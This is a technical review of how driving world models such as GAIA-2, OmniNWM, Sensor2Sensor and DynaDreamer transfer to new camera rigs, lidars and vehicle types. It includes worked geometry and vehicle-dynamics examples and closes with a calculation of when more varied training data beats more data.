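GAIA-2 handles other road users more precisely. Before their 3D boxes reach the network, software projects each box into each camera's image. This calculation puts the boxes on the right pixels for any rig, even if a camera is raised or turned. GAIA-2 receives lanes and crossings as labels without positions, so the software can't project them in the same way.

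The published evidence is a set of generated videos for a sports car, an SUV and a large van, which Russell and colleagues say are the three most common rigs in the training data. The videos are good evidence that one model can generate distinct output for several rigs, but they don't test a rig the model hasn't seen. Wayve's geographic hold-out removed places from the training data, but not rigs. The proposal to replicate Wayve's footage for any vehicle platform therefore goes beyond the results.

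The model would probably work with a camera position between the sports car's and the van's, since it would only have to interpolate. A camera on the roof of a lorry would be harder. Wayve could test this by leaving one van's recordings out of training, generating video for that van's rig and comparing it with the real footage.

### OmniNWM's ray for every pixel

OmniNWM uses a calculated ray map as its control input instead of a learned camera code. The ray map gives each pixel's line of sight in space. Li and colleagues trained the model on nuScenes to generate video for six camera views, along with a depth map and a map of object types for each view.

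The calculation begins with the direction of each line. For the pixel at column u and row v of camera k, which has intrinsics K and orientation R, the direction is

d = R K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ / ‖R K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ‖.

K⁻¹ turns the pixel's position into a direction relative to the camera, R turns that into a direction in the world, and the division sets its length to one. If the camera's centre is at o, the ray is

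p = (o × d, d),

a list of six numbers known as Plücker coordinates. The length of the cross product o × d equals the distance between the ray and the origin. It also stays the same for any starting point on the ray, because (o + λd) × d = o × d for every number λ. The six numbers therefore describe the line and not a particular point on it.

These values still depend on where the origin is. Li and colleagues remove that dependence by expressing every ray relative to one reference camera, for example the front camera in the first frame. With t for a camera's position and the subscript 0 for the reference, their formulas are

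o′ = R₀ R⁻¹ (t − t₀),  d′ = R₀ R⁻¹ d,  p′ = (o′ × d′, d′).

As written, the R⁻¹ in the second formula cancels the R in the definition of d, which would give the rear camera the same viewing directions as the front one. This is presumably a notation error. If R turns camera directions into world directions, the usual transformation applies R₀⁻¹ alone to both t − t₀ and d. The two versions agree when both cameras face along the world's axes, as in the following example.

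The origin is at the corner of a city map, with x pointing right, y down and z forward, in metres. A car has one camera 1.5 metres above the road and another 0.7 metres higher, both with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. For the pixel in the middle column, 100 rows below the centre, multiplying by K⁻¹ gives (0, 0.1, 1). Dividing this vector by its length gives the unit direction d = (0, 0.0995, 0.995) for both cameras.

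| | Lower camera | Upper camera |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the map | (300, −1.5, 800) | (300, −2.2, 800) |
| o × d before normalisation | (−81.1, −298.5, 29.9) | (−81.8, −298.5, 29.9) |
| Position relative to the lower camera | (0, 0, 0) | (0, −0.7, 0) |
| o′ × d′ after normalisation | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.70, 0, 0) |

Before normalisation, the car's position on the map accounts for almost all of the values, and raising the camera changes one of them by less than one per cent. Normalisation leaves only the difference in height.

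The upper camera sits 0.7 metres above the lower one, and this pixel's ray falls one metre for every ten it travels, so it drops 0.7 metres over seven metres. The lower camera would therefore have the same ray for the same pixel after driving seven metres forward. The pixel should show the same thing from both positions if nothing blocks the view or moves. The ray maps as a whole still differ, because the rays for other rows of pixels do not line up in this way.

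A ray map represents a new focal length or mounting angle exactly, without a learned encoder. Training on a surround rig also helps. For example, the six nuScenes cameras together cover nearly every horizontal direction, so most rays from a new rig resemble rays from some training camera.

The first stage of training used one camera at a time. A rear camera moves backwards relative to its first frame whenever the car drives forwards, so the training data probably included many paths that resemble reversing. That may explain why Li and colleagues could demonstrate reversing with the model.

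The choice of reference has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. The upper camera has the value −0.70 only because the lower camera on the same car is the reference. A van's front camera at the same height would be its own reference, so the van's first ray map would be identical to the car's. Driving ten metres forward would also produce the same maps on both vehicles, although the road would move through the van's images a third more slowly. OmniNWM would have to infer the camera's height from the video's real first frame, by judging how far away the road is at each row of the image, and it learned to judge distance only on the nuScenes rig. Ray maps therefore remove the effects of direction and path but may leave the effect of height.

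### OmniNWM on the nuPlan rig

Li and colleagues measured camera-control error with COLMAP, a program that works out camera positions from overlapping images. OmniNWM had no further training before the nuPlan test. A dash in the table means Li and colleagues report no figure.

| Model | FVD, nuScenes | Position error, nuScenes (m) | FVD, nuPlan | Position error, nuPlan (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
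| OmniNWM | 23.63 | 1.18 | 79.24 | 1.65 |
| OmniNWM without normalisation | – | 9.75 | – | – |
| DiST-4D | 25.55 | – | 118.60 | 7.12 |
| UniScene | 71.94 | 7.56 | 147.69 | 8.84 |
| MagicDrive | – | – | 295.47 | 13.50 |

The errors are probably totals over all the frames of a clip, not averages per frame. Without normalisation, the rotation error was 1.71 radians, or 98 degrees, which seems too large to be an average for a car following a road. Earlier research on camera control adds up the errors over all frames, and Li and colleagues say they follow earlier work. The models can still be compared, but a typical frame is probably much less than 1.18 metres out of place.

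The fall from 9.75 to 1.18 metres is the paper's main evidence for normalisation, but it doesn't show transfer to a new rig, because the nuScenes training and validation footage came from the same camera layout. The worked example suggests that normalisation helps even on the same rig because raw rays mostly encode where the car is on the map, which makes it hard for a model to find the car's motion in them. Li and colleagues don't report running the unnormalised model on nuPlan, which they would have needed to do to measure the effect on transfer.

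On nuPlan, OmniNWM's position error was 1.65 metres, while the other models' errors were above 7 metres. The two datasets share Boston and Singapore, so this mostly tests transfer to a new rig and vehicle, though nuPlan's other two cities may also affect the result.

Li and colleagues attribute the other models' errors to overfitting to the nuScenes cameras, but their own figures give this little support. UniScene's error was already 7.56 metres on nuScenes and rose by 17 per cent on nuPlan, while OmniNWM's rose by 40 per cent from a much lower starting point. Most of the gap between the two models on nuPlan therefore already existed on nuScenes. OmniNWM follows a path better than UniScene on either camera rig and loses little accuracy in absolute terms when it moves, which is useful for anyone who needs a simulator. The results are weaker evidence that the ray maps made the move possible.

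Video quality fell further than control. OmniNWM's FVD more than tripled, from 23.63 to 79.24, though part of the rise may come from comparing against different real footage. DiST-4D was almost level with OmniNWM on nuScenes but clearly behind it on nuPlan, so OmniNWM seems to transfer better than at least one model of similar quality. However, the two models differ in much more than their camera input. Ray maps also don't account for other differences between cameras, such as colour, exposure and how much of the bonnet is in view.

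The position error also ignores overall scale, because Li and colleagues first fitted each recovered path to the requested one with a Sim(3) alignment. This finds the scale s, rotation Q and shift b that minimise

Σ ‖gᵢ − (s·Q·eᵢ + b)‖²,

where gᵢ are the requested positions and eᵢ the recovered ones. If a user asks for 12 metres of driving and the video shows 8, evenly slowed throughout, the alignment sets s to 1.5 and the error is zero. A model that misjudges the camera's height makes this kind of mistake, because the road streams past at the wrong speed while the path keeps its shape. The test therefore can't detect the fault that ray maps are most likely to leave behind. Researchers could fix the scale with something they already know, such as the distance between two cameras on the rig or the width of a lane.

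*HelloWorld* also uses ray maps, but keeps them in metres for fleet footage and accounts for the different scales of its general video. It also separates the car's path from the map and boxes. Lanes and boxes drawn as the moving camera would see them already contain the car's motion, which makes it harder to change the path and the scene independently. *HelloWorld* trains its model on some batches with only the path and others with only the map and boxes, so that either input works alone.

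### Lidar with more beams

A spinning lidar fires laser beams at fixed vertical angles, and on flat ground each downward beam traces a ring around the car. For a sensor two metres above the road, beams that point 4 and 5.2 degrees downward make rings with radii of 28.6 and 22.0 metres, with no measurements of the road in between. A sensor with twice as many beams might add a ring at 24.9 metres. A model that had learned the first sensor's pattern would predict no points there.

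In *Towards foundational LiDAR world models with efficient latent flow matching*, Liu, Zhao and Rhinehart (2025) trained a world model on 32-beam lidar from nuScenes and fine-tuned it on KITTI-360, a German dataset with a 64-beam lidar. For comparison, they trained the same design from scratch on KITTI-360. The model divides the space around the car into cells, marks the cells that contain lidar points and compresses the resulting grid. It then predicts the compressed grid for the next three seconds.

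The table shows how well each version predicted the scene one second ahead. The score, intersection over union, is the number of cells occupied in both the prediction and the real scan, as a percentage of the cells occupied in either. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while keeping the original weights fixed.

| Share of KITTI-360 training data | From scratch | Pretrained, all weights fine-tuned | Pretrained, LoRA |
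|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.42 | 20.69 | 18.57 |
| 25% | 18.53 | 21.74 | 22.70 |
| 50% | 21.43 | 22.78 | 23.70 |
| 100% | 23.40 | 24.50 | 24.16 |

Pretraining helped in every comparison, and most when local data was scarce. With 10 per cent of the data, the pretrained model scored 26 per cent higher than the one trained from scratch, compared with only 5 per cent higher on the full dataset. That 10 per cent is about 1,200 frames, or ten minutes of driving at the two frames a second that Liu and colleagues used. With LoRA and half the data, the pretrained model slightly beat the scratch model trained on all of it, so pretraining on nuScenes helped about as much as doubling the local data.

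This result covers only fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues give no score for the nuScenes model on 64-beam data before further training, so the size of the zero-shot loss is unknown. KITTI-360 also comes from a different country and vehicle, so the lidar was not the only thing that changed. Every model trained for 40 passes through its data, but the pretrained one had already made 200 passes through nuScenes. With only 1,200 frames, the model trained from scratch may have stopped training too early, which would exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. The paper's headline gain of 83 per cent comes from a different task, labelling objects in nuScenes, with no change of lidar.

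Liu and colleagues also compared a compressor fine-tuned from the nuScenes version with one trained from scratch on KITTI-360. With all the data, both rebuilt scans almost perfectly, scoring 98.40 and 98.46, but forecasts were better with the fine-tuned compressor, at 24.50 against 24.00. Its encodings had stayed closer to those the forecasting model was trained on. A developer who replaces the compressor for a new lidar may therefore lose some of what the forecasting model learned, even if the new compressor is just as accurate.

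Pretraining helped less when the new data differed more from the original data. Liu and colleagues drove a small robot with a 128-beam lidar through a university building and fine-tuned the nuScenes model on those recordings. With 10 per cent of the data, the pretrained model scored 30.40 and a model trained from scratch scored 27.28. With half the data, the model trained from scratch scored higher, at 35.13 to 34.27, and it stayed ahead with all the data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the indoor recordings, which came from only two locations, were easy to learn without pretraining.

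How a model stores lidar data also affects how easily it can change sensors. A grid of cells can hold scans from any lidar, but the pattern of filled cells still shows the lidar's rings. Liu and colleagues avoid this for one task by merging all the scans of a drive into each frame, which fills the gaps between the rings. The resulting predictions should depend much less on the beam pattern, but they describe the scene rather than what a particular lidar would record. Testing software on raw lidar data would require converting the predictions back into scans.

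### Re-rendering a recorded drive for another rig

A company can test software for its van before the van has driven anywhere by converting old recordings from a car. NVIDIA publishes a procedure for this that uses its NuRec software. The software reconstructs a drive with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small translucent blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. A developer then renders the drive from the new rig's camera positions, cleans up the frames with a separate tool and trains a perception model on the result. Because the geometry comes from the recording, the procedure doesn't need a model that has learned about many rigs.

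Reconstruction works best close to the original camera positions. For example, a van's camera at 2.2 metres can see over parked cars that blocked the original camera's view at 1.5 metres, but the recording has no data on what is behind them. Waymo describes a similar problem with driving a different route through a reconstructed scene, where the image breaks down because observations are missing. A generative model can fill such gaps only by guessing what was there.

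Wayve uses its generative model GAIA-3 to run tests across vehicle rigs. If the traffic in a test scene stays the same while the cameras change, any difference in the results comes from the rig. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and that Wayve pretrained it on ten times as much data, from several continents and vehicle types. Both changes might improve transfer to a new rig.

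James doesn't explain how the conversion works or give a score for any rig. The article reports that GAIA-3 cut the rate at which Wayve rejects synthetic tests to a fifth, but that figure covers all its tests and isn't broken out for new cameras.

### From a dashcam to Waymo's sensors

The most detailed published test of converting footage between rigs is Waymo's *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its model takes one ordinary video, such as dashcam or phone footage, and generates what a Waymo car's eight cameras and lidar would have recorded at the same spot. Ordinary videos show places and accidents that Waymo's own fleet may never encounter.

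Training required recordings of the same drive from both a dashcam and a Waymo car's own sensors, and almost none exist. Wang and colleagues therefore made the pairs artificially. They reconstructed about 100,000 ten-second scenes from Waymo's recordings with a version of Gaussian splatting that handles moving objects, then rendered each scene through simulated dashcams with varied focal lengths, lens distortion, mounting positions and small errors in angle. The model learned to turn the simulated dashcam video back into the real recording, so flaws in the reconstruction affected only the input, and the target was always real sensor data.

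The model treats the dashcam as a ninth view beside the eight it generates. Each view has a ray map relative to the first camera, much as in OmniNWM, and a marker identifies the dashcam as known footage. The lidar output is an image in which each row is a beam angle and each column is a direction around the car. Each pixel stores the distance, the reflection strength, how much the pulse was stretched and whether any light returned. This format follows the layout of Waymo's lidar, so a company with a different lidar would need to retrain that part.

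To limit the mistakes that build up in longer videos, Wang and colleagues generated videos, added the flawed results to the training inputs and trained the model again. The FVD of the front view fell from 288.90 to 278.12.

They tested the conversion against real data from a camera on the front-left bumper of Waymo's cars, which records at the same time as the roof sensors. Over 1,000 three-second sequences, the model reached an FID of 6.47, compared with 8.30 for X-Drive, an existing generator that they adapted to the task. The model's lidar points were also 13 per cent closer to the real ones. Methods that only reconstruct the scene had an FID of about 250, because one camera captures so little of the surroundings.

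This test is better than most because the results can be checked against a real recording. But it covers only one camera in one position on Waymo's own car, and the researchers knew that camera's geometry precisely. Internet videos lack this information. Software can estimate it, and according to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve's Rig3R model infers a rig's structure and calibration when they aren't supplied. Any error in the estimate would carry over into the ray map.

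For real dashcam and internet footage, Wang and colleagues asked 26 people to rank the outputs of three models for realism and agreement with the input. The raters ranked Sensor2Sensor first for 83 per cent of the images made from dashcam video and 85 per cent of those made from internet video. For lidar, the shares were 68 and 58 per cent. The raters could check whether the output agreed with the dashcam video, but not whether it matched what had been behind the car. A forward-facing dashcam captures little or nothing of what several of the eight cameras show, so the model has to invent much of the surroundings. An invented cyclist in the next lane might look realistic and still change the outcome of a test.

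The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, produces the same kind of output but starts from Genie 3, which Google DeepMind had pretrained on a large and varied collection of ordinary video. That video contains no lidar, so Waymo had to train the model further to generate what Waymo's sensors would register. The company has used it to simulate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

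Waymo's examples also include converted videos of drives in Norway, Arches National Park and Death Valley. The generated lidar is harder to trust than the generated camera images. An elephant's shape in the lidar data can be checked against the camera images, but the strength of the reflection depends on its skin, and Waymo's fleet has presumably never scanned an elephant. Converted dashcam videos have a similar problem, because nobody recorded lidar on the Norway drive to compare with the generated data. Waymo could test the generated lidar by driving one of its own cars down a road that someone has already filmed, though only the buildings and the road would match.

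## New vehicles

A van drives differently from a car, even with the same cameras mounted at the same height and angles. A driving world model has to generate the video that the vehicle's cameras would record as it moves, so a wrong assumption about how the vehicle drives produces the wrong video.

A wider vehicle fits through fewer gaps and hits some things that a narrower one would just miss. A longer wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, makes a vehicle turn less sharply at the same steering angle. Weight, tyres and brakes limit how quickly a vehicle can speed up, stop or change direction, and the suspension determines how far the body leans in a bend and dips under braking. A lorry may also pull a trailer, which follows a different path from the lorry. A vehicle's size probably also changes how other people drive. For example, an oncoming driver on a narrow street may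 stop sooner for a van than for a small car.

### From steering angle to path

The kinematic bicycle model replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel and assumes that the wheels don't slip sideways. If L is the wheelbase and δ is the angle of the front wheel, the curvature of the path is

κ = tan δ / L.

The turning radius, measured at the rear axle, is R = 1/κ = L / tan δ. After s metres, the vehicle has turned through s/R radians and moved R(1 − cos(s/R)) metres to the side. The table compares a car and a van that both hold their front wheels at 5 degrees.

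| | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelbase | 2.7 m | 4.3 m |
| Turning radius | 30.9 m | 49.1 m |
| Change of heading after 20 m | 37° | 23° |
| Sideways movement after 20 m | 6.26 m | 4.01 m |

The two paths end about 2.2 metres apart sideways, nearly two-thirds the width of a 3.5-metre lane. The van would have to steer 7.9 degrees to follow the car's path.

A world model that takes the steering angle as input and is trained only on data from the car learns that 5 degrees means a 31-metre radius. If a user simulates the van at 5 degrees, the model will probably show the van turning as tightly as the car.

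Simulators with hand-written rules can have a similar flaw. *GPUDrive* (2024) describes a simulator that moves road users as objects and offers two steering models. The default is a bicycle model. The alternative makes it easier to calculate which action would have produced a recorded movement, which helps in training a policy to imitate recorded drivers. But it ignores vehicle length, so a bus and a small car respond identically to the same command.

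### Speed and curvature as inputs

GAIA-2 takes speed and curvature as inputs instead of steering angle. A curve with a 31-metre radius is the same path for a car and a van, whatever steering angle each needs, so recordings from both can go into one training set without wheelbase figures.

Curvature covers a wide range, from 0.0001 per metre on an almost straight road to 0.1 in a turn with a 10-metre radius. Russell and colleagues therefore compress it with a logarithm:

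symlog(κ) = sign(κ) · log(1 + 1000|κ|) / log(1 + 1000·κ_max).

With κ_max at 0.1, a motorway bend with a 1,000-metre radius maps to 0.15 on a scale that ends at 1. Without the logarithm it would map to 0.01, which the network could easily miss.

Speed and curvature describe the motion that results from steering and braking, but they leave out everything that determines whether a particular vehicle can produce that motion, such as steering delay. If the van's steering responds a fifth of a second later than the car's, at 10 metres per second the van starts the bend two metres later. On the 31-metre curve, that puts it about 1.2 metres outside the car's path after 20 metres.

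Grip also limits how fast a vehicle can take a bend. A vehicle at speed v on a path of curvature κ needs a sideways acceleration of v²κ, and its tyres can provide at most about μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 15 metres per second, the bend with a 31-metre radius requires 7.3 m/s². Dry asphalt with a μ of 0.85 allows 8.3 m/s², but wet stone with a μ of 0.5 allows only 4.9 m/s², so the vehicle would slide wide. Load also affects handling, and a full van accelerates more slowly and leans further than an empty one.

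GAIA-2 accepts speeds up to 75 metres per second. Its inputs allow that speed to be combined with a 10-metre turning radius, which would require a sideways acceleration 57 times that of gravity. When Russell and colleagues requested high speed with strong curvature, the model generated videos of the vehicle driving into fields and forests. In another example, they specified a sharp right turn but no speed, and the vehicle slowed as it veered into oncoming traffic. The model has apparently learned that vehicles slow down to turn, but only from Wayve's own fleet.

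These omissions matter most in a closed-loop test. If the simulator reproduces exactly the curvature a policy commands, the policy can pass on a bend where the real van would run wide.

Speed and curvature are even less adequate for describing the motion of a vehicle with a trailer. In a steady turn, a trailer hitched above the tractor's rear axle follows a radius of √(R² − T²), where R is the radius of the tractor's path and T is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle. If R is 31 metres and T is 12 metres, the trailer cuts about 2.4 metres inside the tractor's path. The trailer takes time to settle into that position, so a lorry entering a bend and one halfway round it can have the same speed and curvature but different trailer angles. A simulator that receives only the current speed and curvature would have to infer the angle from earlier motion or video.

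GAIA-2 has no input for vehicle type, wheelbase or weight, so its only information about the vehicle comes from the camera geometry and any earlier video. Its training data covers three car models and two van types, but the only evidence that it works across them is example videos for three camera rigs. Viewers can't tell from these videos whether the van brakes and leans as a real van would.

### Separating the vehicle from the scene

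Developers can also model the vehicle's behaviour in a separate component. The company comma.ai does this when training the policy for openpilot, driver-assistance software that runs on many production cars. In the simulator that Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the policy outputs a desired curvature and acceleration. A vehicle model converts these into the car's next pose (six numbers giving its position and orientation), accounting for the car's dynamics, steering delay and wind. The world model then generates the image for that pose.

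Changing the vehicle model's settings therefore doesn't require retraining the world model. Because the pose includes roll and pitch, a suitable vehicle model could also specify how far the car's nose dips under braking. GAIA-2 has to learn this from video.

The world model doesn't follow the poses exactly. When Goff and colleagues asked for a sideways shift of half a metre, the generated video showed a smaller one. Even so, the policy trained in this simulator passed all 24 lane-centring tests and 19 of 20 lane-change tests in MetaDrive. A policy trained only on recorded drives passed 5 of the lane-centring tests and 8 of the lane-change tests.

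Goff and colleagues also gave the policy to 500 openpilot users for about two months. It was switched on for 52 per cent of the distance over 40,026 trips. This is encouraging for using one policy across a mixed group of cars, but it can't show transfer to a new car, because they don't state how many car models their training data cover, break the results down by car or hold out any car model. The policy controlled only the steering, while conventional cruise control handled the speed, so the trips didn't test the policy with different brakes.

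### Two tests with altered vehicles

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, built the separation into a latent predictor called VDD, which they use to train a driving policy. They divide the state into the vehicle's own motion m and the surrounding scene e, and factor the prediction as

p(e′, m′ | e, m, a) = p(e′ | e, m) · p(m′ | m, a),

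where a is the action and a prime marks the next moment. Only the second factor, for which they use the bicycle model, depends on the vehicle. The scene model receives just the vehicle's acceleration and rate of turn. This assumes that other road users respond to how the vehicle moves and not to what kind of vehicle it is, which is less safe for a lorry than for a slightly heavier car.

Li, Pan and colleagues trained VDD and a standard latent predictor, DreamerV3, in MetaDrive on a car weighing 1,100 kilograms with a maximum steering angle of 40 degrees. They then scaled the weight and the maximum steering angle by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and ran 100 drives for each of the 25 combinations. DreamerV3's policy did much worse in most of them. VDD's policy was stable when the weight changed, but it also did worse when they halved the maximum steering angle.

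They also tried correcting DreamerV3's commands, much as the van steers 7.9 degrees to match the car's 5. The correction worked better for changes in weight than for reduced steering, because a vehicle that can't turn its wheels far enough can't follow the original path. In the earlier example, the van would have to turn its wheels 53 degrees to match the car's path at 40. Training VDD's policy in imagined vehicles with restricted steering recovered much of the loss. None of these tests changed the wheelbase.

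Most of these results measure the policy, but Li, Pan and colleagues tested the world model itself by comparing surprise scores along a route with the weight and steering limit both at 75 per cent. DreamerV3's surprise rose noticeably in two parts of the route, while VDD's started higher but rose only slightly. This single case study is direct evidence that modelling the vehicle separately helps the world model.

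Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation*, testing their model, DynaDreamer, on vehicles it had never trained on. DynaDreamer predicts top-down images centred on the vehicle, so everything in the image rotates around the vehicle when it turns. At 10 metres per second and 5 degrees of steering, an object 30 metres away shifts by 0.97 metres in a tenth of a second for the car in the earlier example, but by 0.61 metres for the van. A model therefore can't predict the shift from the steering command without information about the vehicle.

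DynaDreamer uses a vehicle's recent commands and movements to estimate seven of its properties, such as weight, axle positions and tyre stiffness. It uses a bicycle model with tyre forces, plus small neural networks that correct the bicycle model's errors, and passes the resulting description to the world model.

DynaDreamer trained in the CARLA simulator on 17 vehicles, including saloon cars, SUVs, vans and trucks, with wheelbases from 2.31 to 5.0 metres. Training also randomised properties such as weight and tyre friction. The model was then tested on a bus with a 5.63-metre wheelbase and a microcar with a 1.52-metre wheelbase. The table gives the percentage of 100 urban drives that reached the destination. STORM is the world model that DynaDreamer extends.

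| Test vehicle | STORM | STORM, vehicle description given only to the policy | DynaDreamer without physics | DynaDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training vehicles | 55 | 32 | 60 | 69 |
| Unseen bus | 71 | 54 | 92 | 90 |
| Unseen microcar | 66 | 38 | 61 | 87 |

The physics made a large difference for the microcar but not for the bus. On a highway map, where the road hardly bends, simplified versions often matched or beat the full system.

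All four policies did better in the bus than in the vehicles they had trained on, so we can't tell from the success rates how much performance they lost by changing vehicles. The bus drives may have been easier, since no method had a collision on the bus. A policy trained on the bus would have given a fairer comparison, as the local policies did in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's tests.

On the two unseen vehicles, DynaDreamer also had a better (lower) surprise score, which measures the world model directly, at 10.6 against 14.2 for STORM. The score was 15.8 when only the policy received the vehicle description, so the world model must receive the description itself to benefit from it.

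The estimates of the vehicle's properties were poor, however, with an average error of 148 per cent on the unseen vehicles. This matters less than it sounds, because the separate values can't be worked out from the vehicle's movements. If its weight, its resistance to turning and all the tyre forces double together, it moves exactly as before. DynaDreamer's motion predictions were still more accurate than those of the simplified versions.

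### Five vehicles in generated video

DynaDreamer and VDD predict simple top-down images. For realistic video, the most carefully controlled test of vehicle behaviour is *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). It uses CARLA to draw the images and CarSim, a detailed simulator of vehicle physics, to calculate the motion. Five vehicles, from a Cooper S to a Cybertruck, each perform an emergency stop and lane changes to the left and right at four speeds, on four road surfaces, in 14 street scenes and under three heights of the sun. Clips can therefore be matched so that only the vehicle differs. The camera follows each vehicle from the same position behind it, which also separates the effect of the vehicle from that of the sensor rig.

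In the CarSim data, the choice of vehicle hardly affected braking distance or the rate of turn in a lane change. Surface and speed mattered far more for braking. Simple physics predicts this, because when grip limits braking, the stopping distance is about v²/(2μg), which does not depend on weight. Each vehicle also followed the same planned path in a lane change, so the steering compensated for differences in wheelbase. The vehicles differed more in how far they pitched and rolled. For vehicles like these, speed and curvature capture most of the motion, but the data included no loaded lorries or trailers.

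Wang, Du and colleagues then tested 12 video models, 11 of them after further training on these clips, and used software to recover the vehicle's motion from each generated video. Ten models' path scores were within 20 per cent of the real clips' score. The models did worse on a group of measures for grip and response to changed conditions. The best, DrivingWorld, reached 91.6 per cent of the real clips' score, and the next reached 82.9 per cent.

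One of these measures checks whether the motion changes in the right direction when the vehicle, the surface or the speed changes. The five general video models got this right in 53 to 58 per cent of cases, slightly better than guessing. The real clips scored only 72 per cent because the recovery software makes errors. The model Epona stayed within the grip limit in 39 per cent of the frames during a manoeuvre, compared with 90 per cent for the real clips.

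DrivingWorld's lead in motion accuracy is partly due to its inputs. It received the vehicle's recorded pose at every step, which already includes the effects of the surface and the vehicle, while the general models received only a first frame and a text description. DrivingWorld ranked ninth of the 12 models on visual quality, measured by FVD, so choosing a simulator by that score would have missed the model with the most accurate motion.

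The benchmark doesn't yet show transfer to a new vehicle, because the models trained on the same five vehicles that appear in the test. The main scores also combine changes of vehicle, surface and speed. Pitch is hard to judge because the recovery software's typical error on real clips was 2.5 degrees, while peak pitch varied between clips by only about 1.2 degrees.

### From a Peterbilt to a Volvo

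Waabi (2026), which builds software for self-driving lorries, has made the boldest claim of transfer between vehicles. It announced in June that its driving policy, trained on a Peterbilt 579, had driven a Volvo VNL Autonomous on highways and city streets without any new recordings, simulated data or fine-tuning. The Volvo has different sensors, controls and physical characteristics, and the company says it needed no human intervention from the first mile.

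The only result in the announcement is that there were no interventions. Waabi doesn't give the distance driven, the number of trips, the location or the traffic conditions, so the result could come from a few easy trips or thousands of hard miles. It also doesn't report how the same policy performs in the Peterbilt on the same roads, or explain how the policy adapts to the Volvo's controls. Some of that adjustment may have happened when the two companies integrated the software with the Volvo. Both vehicles are heavy long-haul tractors, so the change is smaller than one from a car to a van.

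The claim is about a policy, so it doesn't show that a world model can simulate an unfamiliar lorry. A policy can correct for an unfamiliar vehicle as it drives, by steering more when the lorry runs wide, but a simulator has to predict how wide the lorry will run. An error in that prediction would mislead anyone who uses the simulator for testing.

### How many vehicle types a model needs

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of vehicle types in a driving world model's training data while keeping the amount of data fixed. GAIA-2 was trained on five vehicle types and DynaDreamer on 17, but neither team trained a comparison model on fewer. The two systems differ too much for a comparison between them to settle the question.

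The 100,800 VehDyn clips, 20,160 for each of five vehicles, would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on all the clips of a single vehicle and another on 5,040 clips from each of four vehicles, then test both on the fifth. Repeating this with each vehicle held out in turn would show whether the extra types help, and whether they help more when the new vehicle falls between the training vehicles in size than when it is the largest or smallest. To be useful, the experiment would have to give the models the steering and brake commands, which the dataset records, because a model given the finished path has little left to learn about the vehicle.

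## Why varied data can beat more data, and when it cannot

The missing experiment on vehicle types is one case of a wider question. Will a model trained on N examples make smaller errors in a region it has never seen if those examples come from k regions instead of one? The same reasoning applies to a new camera rig or vehicle, with k counting rigs or vehicle types.

Measuring the effect of variety requires keeping the amount of data, N, fixed, because datasets usually grow in amount and variety at once. A fleet that records more hours also visits more streets. The comparison of GenAD with a copy trained only on nuScenes changed both.

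### A small calculation

The calculation below illustrates the trade-off but is not a theory of how neural networks learn. Suppose a model has to learn one number, the distance in metres at which drivers start to brake for a pedestrian. The average distance varies between regions with variance T, and individual drivers vary around their region's average with variance S. The model receives N examples, split evenly among k regions, and uses the average of all N as its prediction for a new region.

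The prediction misses the new region's average partly because that region differs from the typical one, which contributes T. The k training regions are not perfectly typical either, which adds T/k, and the sample of drivers is finite, which adds S/N. If these deviations are independent, their variances add up:

expected squared error = T(1 + 1/k) + S/N.

This leaves out the variation among individual drivers in the new region, which no training data can remove. With T = 1 and S = 100, a region's average typically differs from the overall average by about 1 metre, and an individual driver differs from their region's average by about 10 metres.

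| Regions (k) | Examples (N) | T(1 + 1/k) | S/N | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63,000 | 2.00 | 0.0016 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 2.00 | 0.0005 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1.50 | 0.0016 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 63,000 | 1.10 | 0.0016 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.1000 | 1.20 |

The 63,000 figure matches the size of the training sets in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026), which compared latent world models at equal size.

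Tripling the data from a single region lowers the error by about 0.001. A thousand examples from ten regions give a much lower error than 200,000 from one. The second region lowers the error by 0.50, but the tenth lowers it by only 0.01. Even with unlimited regions, the error cannot fall below T = 1, because how the new region differs from the average cannot be learned from data collected elsewhere. Only information about the new region can lower the error further. Averaging 100 examples from that region, with no other data, would give an error of S/100 = 1, the same as unlimited data from everywhere else.

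### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every region supplies the same number of examples. If the shares differ, the sum of the squared shares replaces 1/k. In the YouTube part of OpenDV-2K, the United States supplies about 61 per cent of the clips and China about 21 per cent. Even if the other countries split the rest evenly, the squares add up to about 0.42. If each country counts as one region, the more than 40 countries are worth about 2.4 equally represented ones. This ignores the variety within the United States, but it shows why a count of countries is of little use without their shares. Sampling the clips more evenly during training would recover much of the loss.

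The examples also have to be independent. Thirteen passes along one street in Las Vegas hold much less information than one pass along each of thirteen streets, so a driving dataset has fewer independent examples than clips. Lilja and colleagues' mapping test fits this, since extra frames from the same drives barely helped on unseen streets.

A real model can also learn more than a single average. For example, it can learn that drivers brake earlier where the speed limit is higher, then use the speed limit signs in a new region to predict when drivers there will brake. This accounts for part of the difference between regions, so T shrinks. But a model can only learn this link from regions with different speed limits, so variety is more valuable than the formula suggests.

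Finally, the formula treats the new region as a random draw from the same population as the training regions, which is doubtful for the Boston company that wants to drive in London.

### When volume wins

With few examples, the S/N term dominates the error. Fifty examples from one region give an error of 4.00. Spreading the fifty over two regions lowers it to 3.50, but collecting a hundred in the same region lowers it to 3.00. Adding a second region helps more than doubling the data only when N exceeds S/T, which is 100 here.

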